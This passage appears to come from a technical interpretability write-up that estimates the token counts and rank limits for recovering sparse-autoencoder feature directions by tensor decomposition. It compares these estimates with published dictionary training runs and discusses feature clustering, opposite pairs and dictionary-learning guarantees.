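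(s/d)^{3/2} / √N

Dividing a feature's weight by this noise gives the signal strength:

λ = (s/m) · (d/s)^{3/2} · √N = d^{3/2} √N / (m√s)

To find a single direction in Gaussian noise at order three, λ must exceed √d for any method to work, and d^{3/4} for the known efficient ones. Solving for N gives

any method: N > s m²/d²

efficient methods: N > s m²/d^{3/2}

"Any method" here means any method that uses only the third-order tensor. The condition for efficient methods agrees with a theorem of Tang and colleagues, whose polynomial-time test detects a cumulant of size ρ once ρ is well above d^{q/4}/√N.

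For d = 4,096 and s = 100, the two conditions give:

| Features m | Tokens, any method | Tokens, efficient methods | m/d^{3/2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 25,600 | 1.6 million | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 6.6 million | 420 million | 4 |
| 16,777,216 | 1.7 billion | 110 billion | 64 |

The token counts are proportional to s, so 300 active features per token would triple them. The target number of active latents ranges from 10 to 150 in the dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues.

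The plain sample cumulant may need more tokens than the "any method" column shows because of the false peaks at individual tokens. An activation of length √s adds s^{3/2}/N to the score in its own direction. This must be smaller than s/m, so N must be greater than m√s, or about 10 million tokens for a million features. In all three rows, the efficient methods already need more tokens than this.

### More data does not raise the rank limit

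The noise that hides a feature has two sources, the finite sample and the other features' terms in the tensor. Adding their variances gives a single condition for efficient recovery at order three:

m/d^{3/2} + s m²/(d^{3/2} N) < 1

The first term does not depend on the number of tokens, N. For a million features at d = 4,096 it equals 4, so the condition fails however many tokens are used. The 420 million tokens in the table would make the sampling noise tolerable but would not solve the rank problem. For 65,536 features the first term is 0.25, and about 2.2 million tokens satisfy the whole condition.

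The two terms are equal at N = sm, which is 105 million tokens for a million features. Beyond that point, the other features are the larger source of noise, and collecting more tokens helps less and less.

Extra data cannot make a decomposition unique either. At d = 4,096, order-three decompositions stop being unique at 2.8 million directions, so no number of tokens could determine 16.8 million features, including the 1.7 billion listed for them. Averaging over more tokens also doesn't remove the cross terms from features that fire together, because those terms are part of the exact tensor.

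A higher order does raise the limit. The same calculation at order four gives

m/d² + s²m²/(d²N) < 1

For a million features at d = 4,096, the first term is 1/16, and about 700 million tokens are enough to satisfy the condition. By this estimate, a million independent, equally frequent features would be recoverable from the fourth-order tensor but not from the third-order one. Using the fourth-order tensor requires either working with a much larger tensor or computing a very large number of products from the activations.

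### How much a warm start helps

Anandkumar and colleagues prove sample-size bounds for an actual algorithm, the power iteration described above. They use fourth-order cumulants and assume independent features with random directions and equal frequencies. The algorithm also needs a warm start, which is an initial guess already fairly close to each true direction. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of tokens it needs is

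max(sm, s²m²/d³)

as long as m is well below d². Both terms follow from their bound on the sampling error, which is about s²/N + √(s⁴/(d³N)). The number of features does not appear in this error, because the size of an activation depends only on how many features are active. It enters through the weight s/m, which the error has to stay below.

If the sources are dense, meaning that every source is active in every sample, s equals m and the requirement becomes max(m², m⁴/d³). When m is close to d², this is about m^{2.5}, the figure they highlight. For d = 4,096 and s = 100:

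| Features m | Sparse, warm start | Dense, warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 105 million | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 16,777,216 | 1.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^18 |

In the first row, sparsity reduces the requirement by a factor of about 170,000. The second row is at m = d², the edge of the range the theorem covers, so it shows only the scale of the numbers.

Without a warm start, the requirement is sm² tokens, which has been proven only for m proportional to d. The error must be about d times smaller than with a warm start, because the algorithm must first find its own starting points in the noisy tensor. For 8,192 features at d = 4,096, this requires 6.7 billion tokens instead of the 0.8 million needed with a warm start. The number of starting points also grows at least as fast as m^(c·m²/d²), where c is a constant. If c were 1, this example would need 4.5 × 10^15 starting points.

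A trained sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate directions that could serve as warm starts for power iteration. Running power iteration from those directions would test whether they are close to terms in the tensor, but it would not show that tensor decomposition could have found them without the autoencoder.

Even with unlimited data, the recovered directions have an error of about √m/d^{3/2}, because the true directions are not exactly perpendicular. For a million features at this width, this error is about 0.004.

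### Comparing with published training runs

Sparse autoencoder projects generally have enough tokens for a third-order tensor under these assumptions. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their GPT-4 dictionary. Smaller runs are also common. For example, *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on steering model behaviour, reports training dictionaries of 131,072 latents on 500 million tokens.

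The next table compares these figures with the efficient estimate, s m²/d^{3/2}, with s = 100. The comparison treats every latent as one feature and accounts only for sampling noise. The GPT-4 widths are assumptions, as before.

| Model | d | Latents | Tokens used | Tokens needed | Used / needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 131,072 | 500 million | 6.6 million | 76 |
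| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 510 million | 31 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 990 million | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 40 billion | 107 billion | 0.4 |
| | 8,192 | 16,777,216 | 40 billion | 38 billion | 1.1 |
| | 12,288 | 16,777,216 | 40 billion | 21 billion | 1.9 |

GPT-4 is the only model that may have too few tokens, and whether it does depends on its undisclosed width. The two Gemma models have plenty of tokens, but a million features is 5 to 10 times d^{3/2}, so rank is the tighter constraint.

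The tensor method's data requirement grows much faster with dictionary size than the autoencoder's. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens their GPT-4 autoencoders needed to converge grew as about m^{0.65}, where m is the dictionary size. By that rule, doubling the dictionary takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, whereas the tensor estimate quadruples. Gao and colleagues add that their trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that train each latent would shrink toward zero.

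### Rare features

All the estimates so far assume that features are equally frequent, which is far from true of language. The guarantee for power iteration at order three requires the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest to be at most about √d or d^{3/2}/m, whichever is smaller. At d = 4,096 with 65,536 features, the allowed ratio is about 4, ignoring constants. Since a feature's weight is roughly proportional to its frequency, real features would violate this condition by many orders of magnitude.

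For a feature of strength 1 that fires with frequency f, the weight is f instead of s/m, and the two conditions become

any method: N > s³/(d² f²)

efficient methods: N > s³/(d^{3/2} f²)

The total number of features has dropped out. At d = 4,096 and s = 100:

| Feature fires once in | Tokens, any method | Tokens, efficient methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 6 million | 380 million |
| 1 million tokens | 60 billion | 3.8 trillion |
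| 12 million tokens | 8.6 trillion | 550 trillion |
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^18 |

The third row matches the concepts that had about an even chance of getting their own latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. With the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run, efficient third-order methods could find only features that fire at least once in about 100,000 tokens, which makes them more than 100 times as common as those concepts.

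A feature ten times rarer needs 100 times as many tokens, and therefore ten times as many firings. With the best possible method, about 600 firings are enough for a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, but a feature that fires on one in a billion needs 60 million. Each firing adds the same amount to the sum, but every other token adds noise, and a rarer feature has more of those tokens per firing.

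The sampling noise comes from all the features active on each token. Subtracting the strongest terms from the finished tensor would help with the rank limit but would not reduce this noise. Reducing it would require subtracting the common features from each activation before averaging.

The weight scales with the cube of a feature's strength, so the number of tokens needed falls with the sixth power of that strength. A feature twice as strong needs 1/64 as many tokens.

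Choosing the text also helps. Suppose a researcher can select passages where the feature is 1,000 times as common as usual, without losing any of its firings. The average then needs only a millionth as many tokens. Finding them means searching 1,000 times as many tokens as are kept, so the total amount of text searched still falls by a factor of 1,000. This works only for features that someone already suspects exist.

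### Very large activations

The estimates also assume that no small group of tokens dominates the averages, but in many models one does. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Its share ranged from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was 97% in GPT-2. The cause is a few tokens, often the first in a text, that have enormous values in a few coordinates.

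Cubing makes this worse. Suppose the first token in every 1,024 accounts for 97% of the variance. Its activation vector is then about 180 times as long as an ordinary one, and in a third-order average it counts as much as six million ordinary tokens.

Leaving out the first position sometimes solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. For models like Qwen, Delisle and Tan remove the direction from every activation before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. The same step would suit a tensor. It removes only one dimension out of several thousand, and the component removed from a random feature direction would be only about 1/√d of that direction's length, or 1.6% at d = 4,096.

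Common ways of preparing activations remove outliers to different degrees. Lieberum and colleagues exclude special tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, then divide all activations by one fixed number, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to the same length. This removes the outliers but makes independent features dependent.

Discarding extreme values is risky because a sparse feature looks like an outlier in its own direction. With s = 100 and d = 4,096, the other features give a projection onto that direction a standard deviation of about 0.16. A feature that fires with strength 1 moves the projection by 6.4 standard deviations, so a rule that dropped everything beyond five standard deviations would delete the signal along with the outliers. Because this shift is so large, a feature can also be visible on a single token even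 when its term in the averaged tensor is far below the noise.

Variance can be uneven across directions even without extreme outliers. *On the Estimation of Gaussian Moment Tensors* (Al-Ghattas, Chen and Sanz-Alonso, 2025) shows that, for Gaussian data and even orders, the error of a sample moment depends on an effective dimension r instead of the width d. The effective dimension is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction, so r equals d when all directions have equal variance and is about 1.03 when one direction has 97% of the variance.

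The sample moment needs N well above r^{q/2}. A dominant direction lowers this requirement by making r small, but the formula measures error relative to that direction's variance, and an ordinary feature is tiny on that scale. Even in Llama-3.1-8B without first tokens, one direction has 3% of the variance, about 120 times an equal share, so r is at most 33.

The estimates for finding a feature assumed equal shares. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. This would make the assumption true, and the rescaling can be undone after the decomposition. But whitening also amplifies directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise.

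Al-Ghattas and colleagues also compare the sample moment with an estimate calculated from the covariance matrix alone, which is valid for Gaussian data and needs only N well above r. The fourth-order cumulant is the difference between the two, so nearly all of its sampling error should come from the fourth moment.

Heavier tails generally weaken the guarantees. If the probability of large projections falls exponentially instead of at the faster Gaussian rate, the error bound of Tang and colleagues for the plain sample cumulant rises from d^{q/2}/N to d^q/N. At order three and d = 4,096, the number of tokens needed to reduce this term to 1 rises from 262,144 to 68.7 billion. The bound has to hold with probability extremely close to 1, so the average error may be much smaller.

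### Tokens from the same text

Finally, the formulas treat tokens as independent samples, although neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and often the same words. A standard correction from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If each text has L tokens, and the contributions of any two of them to the average have correlation ρ, then N tokens are worth about

N / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For texts of 1,024 tokens and ρ = 0.01, 16 billion tokens are worth 1.4 billion. That is still more than the 510 million and 990 million that the two Gemma 2 models need in the table above, but the margin is much smaller. Shorter texts lose less. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, and with the same correlation their 40 billion tokens would be worth about 25 billion.

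Lieberum and colleagues shuffle activations in groups of about a million so that successive training steps use varied text. Shuffling does not help here, because the order of the tokens has no effect on an average.

Dependence is likely to matter most for rare features, which tend to fire in bursts. A feature that fires on average once in a billion tokens would fire about 40 times in the GPT-4 run, and all 40 could come from a single document. The feature's apparent direction would then include whatever else was distinctive about that document.

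Repeated passes over the same text don't make an average more accurate either. Delisle and Tan trained each of their autoencoders on about 82 million activations from 5 million tokens, so each token appeared about 16 times. Gradient descent can make use of the repetition, but N for a moment tensor would still be 5 million.

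## Checking whether the feature directions are random enough

More tokens make the estimated tensor more accurate but don't change its directions. The d^{3/2} limit applies to random directions, so it may be too high or too low for a model's features if their directions are not close to random.

No one can directly observe a model's feature directions, so the evidence comes from the decoder columns of sparse autoencoders. Those columns clearly differ from random directions, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the autoencoder.

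### Learned directions against a random baseline

The cosine of two independent random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.0156 at d = 4,096. A large set contains so many pairs that some will have larger cosines. He and colleagues generated as many random directions in 4,096 dimensions as their Llama Scope dictionaries have latents. The largest cosine between any two was 0.09 for 32,768 directions and 0.10 for 131,072. A single pair of latents with a cosine of 0.2 would therefore be strong evidence that the directions are not random.

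To compare real latents with this baseline, they started from a latent that responds to historical events that harmed many people. They collected its six nearest neighbours in each of two 32,768-latent dictionaries and its 24 nearest in a 131,072-latent dictionary, all trained on the same layer. These 36 latents share a theme, with separate latents for the Holocaust, the Vietnam War, pandemics and the names of hurricanes. The lowest cosine between any two was 0.28, which is 18 standard deviations above zero.

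The team assembled that one cluster by looking for neighbours. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) looked at whole dictionaries instead. For several Gemma Scope dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they computed the cosine between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbour. Among 262,144 random directions at this model's width, a typical nearest neighbour would have a cosine of about 0.09. Most of the measured values were far higher, but few were close to 1.

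Latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries cluster in a similar way, at several distances. Near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. The largest dictionary has eleven San Francisco latents, which lie close to the single one in the smallest dictionary, so feature splitting adds to the clustering as dictionaries grow.

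### What may come from the autoencoder

Some of the closest pairs are training artifacts. In several of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined these latents in one dictionary of 262,144 latents, and in every case the neighbour was dead, meaning it never activated in more than 250 million tokens. Removing dead latents before measuring the geometry would exclude these pairs.

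Live latents can also be near-duplicates. The same team trained a dictionary of 7,680 latents on an image-recognition network, and a meaningful fraction of them had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations does little to prevent this, because the sum is the same whether two identical latents share an activation or one latent carries all of it.

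Clusters can also appear when the underlying features are perpendicular. An autoencoder tends to merge a child feature's direction v with its parent's direction u. If several children share a parent and all the features are perpendicular with equal length, the merged directions u + v and u + v′ have a cosine of 0.5. A weaker shared part is enough to produce the Llama cluster, since adding 0.62u to every specific direction gives each pair a cosine of 0.28. The 36 latents could therefore be specific features mixed with one general "disaster" direction.

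Even if this explanation is right and the model's own features are perpendicular, the third-order cumulant used for tensor decomposition would still contain a similar cluster, because it merges the same directions.

There is also evidence that a network can produce clusters without a sparse autoencoder. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress the presence or absence of 10,000 known words into a few hundred dimensions and then restore it. Related words formed clusters at 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months also formed a circle.

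Their explanation is that overlap between correlated features can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, part of the signal for one helps reconstruct the other. Keeping 10,000 features separate and filtering out their interference requires weights whose squares sum to about 10,000. Using the correlations in a 1,000-dimensional space requires a sum of only about 1,000. A penalty on large weights favours the second arrangement, and language models are usually trained with such a penalty. These networks are much simpler than language models, but they make it plausible that some of the clustering is in the model itself.

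Two observations from He and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared dictionaries with different activation functions and found that latents in one generally matched latents in the other much more closely than chance would produce. The larger dictionary also had a latent specifically for Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller dictionaries covered historical movements in general. Neither observation is conclusive, because the autoencoders were all trained to explain the same activations sparsely.

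### Close pairs, opposite pairs and curves

Some patterns cause trouble for tensor decomposition even when few features are present. Suppose feature splitting leaves two equally frequent features at a cosine of 0.95, an angle of 18 degrees. Let u be the unit direction halfway between them and e the unit direction perpendicular to u in their plane. The two features are then 0.987u + 0.158e and 0.987u − 0.158e, and their third-order terms add up to

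1.93 u⊗u⊗u + 0.049 (u⊗e⊗e + e⊗u⊗e + e⊗e⊗u)

A single strong feature in direction u would produce only the first part, so the second part is the only evidence that there are two features. Its size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 0.086, compared with 1 for an isolated feature. A signal about 12 times weaker needs about 140 times as many tokens to stand out from the same sampling noise. The two features can still be distinguished if the tensor is exact, so the difficulty is in estimating the tensor accurately rather than in the uniqueness of its decomposition.

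Opposite pairs cause a different problem. If two features have directions w and −w and fire independently, equally often and equally strongly, their third-order terms cancel exactly:

c w^{⊗3} + c (−w)^{⊗3} = 0

When two features point in opposite directions, their signs disappear at order four and the terms merge into 2c w^{⊗4}, which looks like one feature. At order three, the terms partly cancel. If one feature fires on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.5%, the remaining weight is 0.0048, about the same as for a single feature that fires on 0.5% of tokens. A sparse autoencoder can distinguish the two features because some tokens push the activation one way along the line and others push it the opposite way.

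Small networks can represent features as pairs pointing in opposite directions. Prieto and colleagues compressed twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. The task was artificial, so the result does not show how common opposite pairs are in language models.

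An autoencoder can also create opposite pairs from a feature with several dimensions. A ReLU latent can't take negative values, so covering both directions along an axis takes two latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial multidimensional features that varied in strength, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They think the autoencoders used one latent for the positive direction of each axis and one for the negative.

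The result was different when the strength was fixed and the feature could take any value on a circle. The autoencoder could keep reducing its loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own latent. The team shows solutions with 4, 8 and 24 latents, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. For features on hollow spheres in more dimensions, the autoencoder could use at least 10,000.

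In one simulation, a common curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million covered only 3 million features. If real features behaved like this, dictionary size would be a poor guide to the number of features. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in practice. They think features that vary in strength are more realistic, and those needed few latents.

The tensor of a circle does not determine the number of features either. If points are spread evenly around a circle centred on zero, opposite points cancel at order three, so the circle contributes nothing. At order four, its contribution is the same in every direction within the plane. Any three lines in the plane spaced 60 degrees apart reproduce it, but two lines cannot. Order six requires four lines. The rank therefore depends on the order of the tensor, and the recovered lines have no special meaning.

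Separate features can produce the same result. An idealised version of the days of the week has seven evenly spaced directions on such a circle, with exactly one active at a time. Their tensors have the same form as the continuous circle's at every order up to six, so a decomposition at those orders cannot find the seven directions.

### Why the limit can fail both ways

The algorithms that work up to rank d^{3/2} and Wein's evidence that efficient methods fail above that rank both assume random directions. If the directions are not random, neither result applies, though the algorithms may still work below d^{3/2} and efficient methods may still fail above it.

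A cluster shows how the algorithms can fail. As Kothari and colleagues explain, the known d^{3/2} methods rely on the tensor's score being highest near the true directions. Take 24 directions of equal weight, with every pair at a cosine of 0.28, the lowest value in the Llama cluster. The score of a true direction is

1 + 23 × 0.28³ = 1.5

The direction through the centre of the cluster has a cosine of 0.557 with each of the 24, so its score is

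24 × 0.557³ = 4.1

The highest peak is therefore at the centre, not at a feature. Tensor power iteration ends at the centre even if it starts exactly at a true direction. Its cosine with that direction is 0.87, 0.66 and 0.58 after one, two and three updates. At order four the centre still scores higher, by 2.3 to 1.1. The true directions first score higher than the centre at order six.

These 24 directions are still easy to recover if the tensor contains nothing else. They are linearly independent, so simultaneous diagonalization finds all of them exactly. Methods that need nearly perpendicular directions fail on the cluster, even though the decomposition is still unique. In a large dictionary, a researcher would first have to isolate the cluster from tens of thousands of other directions.

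Other kinds of structure make the problem easier. Suppose each feature's direction is a mixture of just two coordinates, and no two features use the same pair. At d = 4,096 there can be 8.4 million such features, 32 times d^{3/2}. The feature that mixes coordinates a and b, in proportions x and y with weight c, is the only one that contributes to these two entries:

T_aab = c x²y and T_abb = c xy²

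Their ratio is y/x, which gives the direction, and either entry then gives the weight. This requires knowing in advance that every direction has this form, and the residual stream has no preferred coordinates that would make the form likely. But in this case, exceeding d^{3/2} clearly does not make recovery hard. A researcher who knows the form can even recover more directions than the uniqueness count of 2.8 million.

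Groups of features in perpendicular subspaces are a milder example. The 4,096 dimensions could be divided into 64 perpendicular subspaces of 64 dimensions, each containing 256 random directions, for a total of 16,384 directions, or four times the width. The full set is far from random, so the theorems about random directions do not cover it. But the directions within each subspace are random, and 256 is only half of 64^{3/2} = 512. Constant and logarithmic factors aside, the usual algorithms should work on each subspace separately.

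A researcher could find the subspaces from the tensor itself. In general, the only matrices that commute with every slice of the tensor are those that multiply each subspace by its own constant. Such a matrix can be found by solving only linear equations, and its eigenspaces are the subspaces. Splitting the problem also reduces the computation. At the d^{6.05} growth rate of the algorithm by Ding and colleagues, the 64 small problems together take about a billionth of the work of one full-width problem. However, the 64 subspaces can hold at most 512 directions each, or 32,768 in total, which is an eighth of d^{3/2}.

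### Guarantees that do not need randomness

Some algorithms for third-order tensors work for nearly all directions, including clustered ones, but they handle far fewer of them. The simplest way past d directions uses a matrix that Volker Strassen introduced in 1983. Take three slices of the tensor, M_1, M_2 and M_3, and arrange them in blocks:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | M_3 | −M_2 |
| −M_3 | 0 | M_1 |
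| M_2 | −M_1 | 0 |

For a tensor with a single direction w, each slice is a number times wwᵀ. The three numbers form a 3 × 3 matrix with the same pattern of signs, which always has rank 2. Each direction therefore adds 2 to the rank of the large matrix. That matrix has 3d rows, so its rank is at most 3d, which allows up to 1.5d directions.

Koszul–Young flattenings extend this idea to 2p + 1 slices. As p grows, the limit rises through 1.5d, 1.67d and 1.75d towards 2d. Kothari and colleagues used these flattenings in a decomposition algorithm that searches their column spaces for vectors with the product structure that a single term would produce.

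At d = 4,096, the explicit version of the theorem proves that the algorithm works for about 4,900 directions, fewer than 2d = 8,192, using a matrix with about 200 million rows. The theorem also applies to terms that combine three unrelated vectors, whereas each term in a moment tensor repeats the same vector three times. These symmetric tensors form a set of measure zero among all tensors, so a theorem about generic tensors may not hold for them. The paper lists the symmetric case as an open problem and leaves robustness to noise for future work.

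Kothari and colleagues also proved limits on this approach. No matrix of the Koszul–Young type can be used to count more than 2d terms by adding up ranks. For a broader class of matrices, whose entries are polynomials of fixed degree in the tensor's entries, the limit is a constant multiple of d. They take this as a sign that generic directions may be fundamentally harder than random ones. At d = 4,096, their bound for degree-two polynomials is about a million terms, four times d^{3/2}, so it does not rule out a much better method at this width.

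Kruskal's condition applies to moment tensors, and Sivan has shown how to find the decomposition efficiently when it holds. For a third-order tensor, the algorithm begins with Strassen's block pattern, using random weighted sums of the slices. It then builds a second matrix of the same kind, taking the weights from the null space of the first matrix (the vectors it sends to zero). Multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first, within the space that the directions occupy, gives a matrix with a different eigenvalue for each direction, and these eigenvalues separate the terms.

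The weights of the first matrix always lie in its own null space, so the algorithm needs at least one more dimension in that space to choose different weights. With m directions, the first matrix has rank 2m and its null space has 3d − 2m dimensions. The algorithm therefore requires 3d − 2m ≥ 2, which allows at most 6,143 directions at d = 4,096. The matrices have only 12,288 rows, so their size is not an obstacle.

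Sivan's algorithm works under a weaker condition than Kruskal's, due to Benjamin Lovitz and Fedor Petrov. For a symmetric third-order tensor, every set of two or more directions must satisfy

3 × (dimension of the space they span) ≥ 2 × (number of directions) + 2

Under the Lovitz–Petrov condition, two directions must therefore span a plane, three must span three dimensions, and five must span at least four. Kruskal's condition is much stricter: if five directions lie in a four-dimensional space, it fails for any tensor with more than five terms, however well the other directions are spread out. The Lovitz–Petrov condition allows such a group, so it is better suited to features that share a small subspace.

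A researcher can check the Lovitz–Petrov condition efficiently, whereas checking Kruskal's is NP-hard. After decomposing a tensor, the researcher can therefore certify that the decomposition is unique. Two exactly opposite directions fail both conditions because they span only a line, and three directions in one plane also fail both. Learned directions will rarely fail exactly, but latents spread around a circle come close to failing, and small errors could then have large effects.

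Sivan assumes exact arithmetic and an exact tensor. The algorithm relies on identifying which eigenvalues of the first matrix are zero, and sampling noise would make those eigenvalues small but nonzero. No published guarantee covers an estimated tensor with close to 6,143 directions.

Even computing the rank of a third-order tensor is NP-hard, so no efficient method can handle every tensor unless P = NP. This worst-case result does not show that the tensors of language models are hard to handle.

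Randomness matters much less at order four, as Ma and colleagues showed with their d²/10 guarantee. Kothari and colleagues point out that algorithms for generic fourth-order tensors already handle a constant multiple of d² directions, which matches the expected limit for random directions.

A newer approach may improve the constant. In *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension*, Shi, Lindberg and Kileel (2025) solve linear equations to fill in higher-order moments that the fourth-order tensor does not contain. They prove that this works for symmetric tensors with up to 2d − 1 generic directions, or 8,191 at d = 4,096. They conjecture that it works up to a multiple of d² and have computer-assisted proofs for widths from 3 to 18.

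The guarantees compare as follows at d = 4,096. The figures for random directions and for perturbed ones leave out constants or logarithms.

| Order | Assumption about the directions | Growth | Number at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Linearly independent | d | 4,096 |
| 3 | Kruskal or Lovitz–Petrov condition | (3d − 2)/2 | 6,143 |
| 3 | Generic, with three unrelated vectors per term | nearly 2d | 8,192 (about 4,900 proven) |
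| 3 | Random | d^{3/2} | 262,144 |
| 4 | Arbitrary with a small random perturbation | d²/10 | 1.7 million |

Without randomness, the range in which an algorithm is proved to work at order three falls by a factor of more than 30. Problems beyond the proven range may still be solvable.

### What a dictionary's size still implies

The 131,072-latent Llama dictionary is half as large as d^{3/2}. If its directions were random, known algorithms should be able to recover them from an exact third-order tensor, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the directions are visibly clustered, and 131,072 is about 21 times the 6,143 that Sivan's result allows. The dictionary being smaller than d^{3/2} is therefore no reason to expect tensor decomposition to work on it.

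The million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B has 4.9 times d^{3/2} latents, but its size alone does not prove that efficient recovery is impossible. Its directions could have structure that some algorithm can exploit, as in the example with two coordinates per feature. Nobody has identified such structure in a real dictionary, and the clusters found so far make the known methods work worse. Failure still seems more likely than success because of these two observations, not because of the theorem about random directions.

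The uniqueness count is more robust. It requires only generic directions, so clustering does not change it. If there are more features than this count, recovering them from the third-order tensor would require knowing more about their form. Even with fewer features, close pairs may be impossible to separate in practice.

### A test with real decoder directions

An experiment could replace the randomness assumption with measured directions. Take the decoder of a public dictionary, remove dead latents and duplicates, and treat the remaining directions as the true features of an artificial dataset. Because the directions are known, there is no need to generate activations at first. For weights c_i, the exact product that power iteration uses is

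T(v, v, ·) = Σ_i c_i (w_i·v)² w_i

With 32,768 latents at d = 4,096, each update takes about 270 million multiplications. A search with 100,000 starting points and 30 updates each would take about 8 × 10^14 multiplications, a modest job for one modern GPU. The main result would be the fraction of true directions that the search recovers with a cosine of at least 0.95.

The experiment needs two controls with the same number of directions as the real set. One should use uniformly random directions. The other should use random directions with the same covariance as the real ones, so that some parts of the space are more crowded but there are no local clusters. Comparing results across the three sets would show whether any loss of accuracy comes from the overall spread of the directions or from the clusters.

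Repeating the test with different numbers of latents would show at what number recovery starts to fail. Choosing the latents at random would thin out the clusters and make small sets look more random than large ones, so some runs should keep groups of neighbours together. Starting half of the searches close to true directions would distinguish searches that never get near a feature from those that start at a feature but drift towards the centre of its cluster.

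Further runs could add, one at a time, measured firing rates, a finite number of tokens, and features that fire together. If, in the first run, power iteration failed at a much smaller number of real directions than random ones, d^{3/2} would be too high a limit for power iteration on that dictionary. A different algorithm might still do better, so the same directions should also be tested with a method that does not look for peaks. Sivan's algorithm is one such method, and would be tested on sets of up to 6,143 directions with gradually increasing noise.

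## What a crossed threshold says about sparse autoencoder training

The rank thresholds of tensor decomposition do not apply to sparse autoencoder training because it uses individual activations, each with few active features.

Suppose each token has exactly one active feature, d = 4,096, and the layer has d² = 16.8 million random feature directions. Every activation is then a positive multiple of one feature's direction. Two tokens that share a feature have activations with a cosine of exactly 1, while the closest two directions have a cosine of only about 0.13. Grouping parallel activations therefore recovers every direction that appears in the text. The third-order tensor of the same data does not determine the directions, because its decomposition stops being unique at 2.8 million of them.

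The third-order tensor of the triangle in the plane also fits directions at 0, 135 and 225 degrees, so it can't distinguish the two sets of directions. If only one feature is active at a time, two parallel activations from the second feature are enough to tell them apart, because they lie at 120 degrees in one dataset and at 135 in the other. Averaging loses this information only because the tensor stops at a fixed order. Higher-order averages would also distinguish the datasets, and for bounded data the averages of all orders together determine the whole distribution.

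### Comparing two activations

When several features are active, two activations that share one are no longer parallel, but the shared feature still increases their dot product. Let each activation be the sum of s random unit directions in d dimensions. The dot product of two activations is a sum of s² cosines. If the tokens share no feature, each cosine has a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign, so the total is typically about s/√d. A shared feature adds 1 to this total.

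At d = 4,096, the background is 0.16 with ten active features, so a shared feature stands out clearly. With 64 active features the background equals the signal, and with 300 it is 4.7 times as large. The crossover at 64 is the square root of the width, which is why that quantity appears in the theory of dictionary learning.

The usable number of active features is well below √d because a method has to compare a huge number of pairs. With 20 active out of a million equally common features, about 0.04% of pairs share an active feature. About 0.07% of the other pairs have a dot product above 1 by chance, so false matches already outnumber true ones.

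A third-order tensor doesn't record which tokens resembled each other. The sum of the raw moment's squared entries equals the average cubed dot product over all pairs of tokens, so with N tokens, a single revealing pair is one of N² terms.

Measuring a feature along a known direction is much easier than finding the direction. With 100 active features, the noise in one activation's projection onto a known direction is 0.16, a tenth of the noise in comparing two activations. An autoencoder whose dictionary is already nearly right can therefore handle far more active features than a method that starts by comparing pairs of activations.

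### Guarantees from dictionary learning

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) turned the pairwise comparison into an algorithm with a proof. The algorithm links every two samples whose dot product is large. All the samples containing a given feature form a dense cluster, and each sample belongs to s overlapping clusters. The algorithm finds the clusters by checking how triples of samples are linked. Within a cluster, the data vary most along the shared feature's direction, so the top singular vector estimates that direction, and later steps refine the estimate.

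This method has no d^{3/2} limit. It needs incoherence, meaning that every pair of directions is close to perpendicular, and random directions satisfy this even when there are d^100 of them. The limit falls instead on the number of active features:

s ≤ c √d / (μ log d)

Here c is a small constant and μ is √d times the largest cosine between two directions. For the 131,072 random directions generated for comparison with Llama Scope, the largest cosine was 0.10, so μ is 6.4. With c = 1 and d = 4,096, the bound is about one active feature. The cluster of 36 Llama latents has cosines of at least 0.28, which lowers the bound to less than one. These constants come from the proof, and a practical version might allow many more active features. √d alone is a more generous guide, giving 64 active features at a width of 4,096 and 91 at 8,192.

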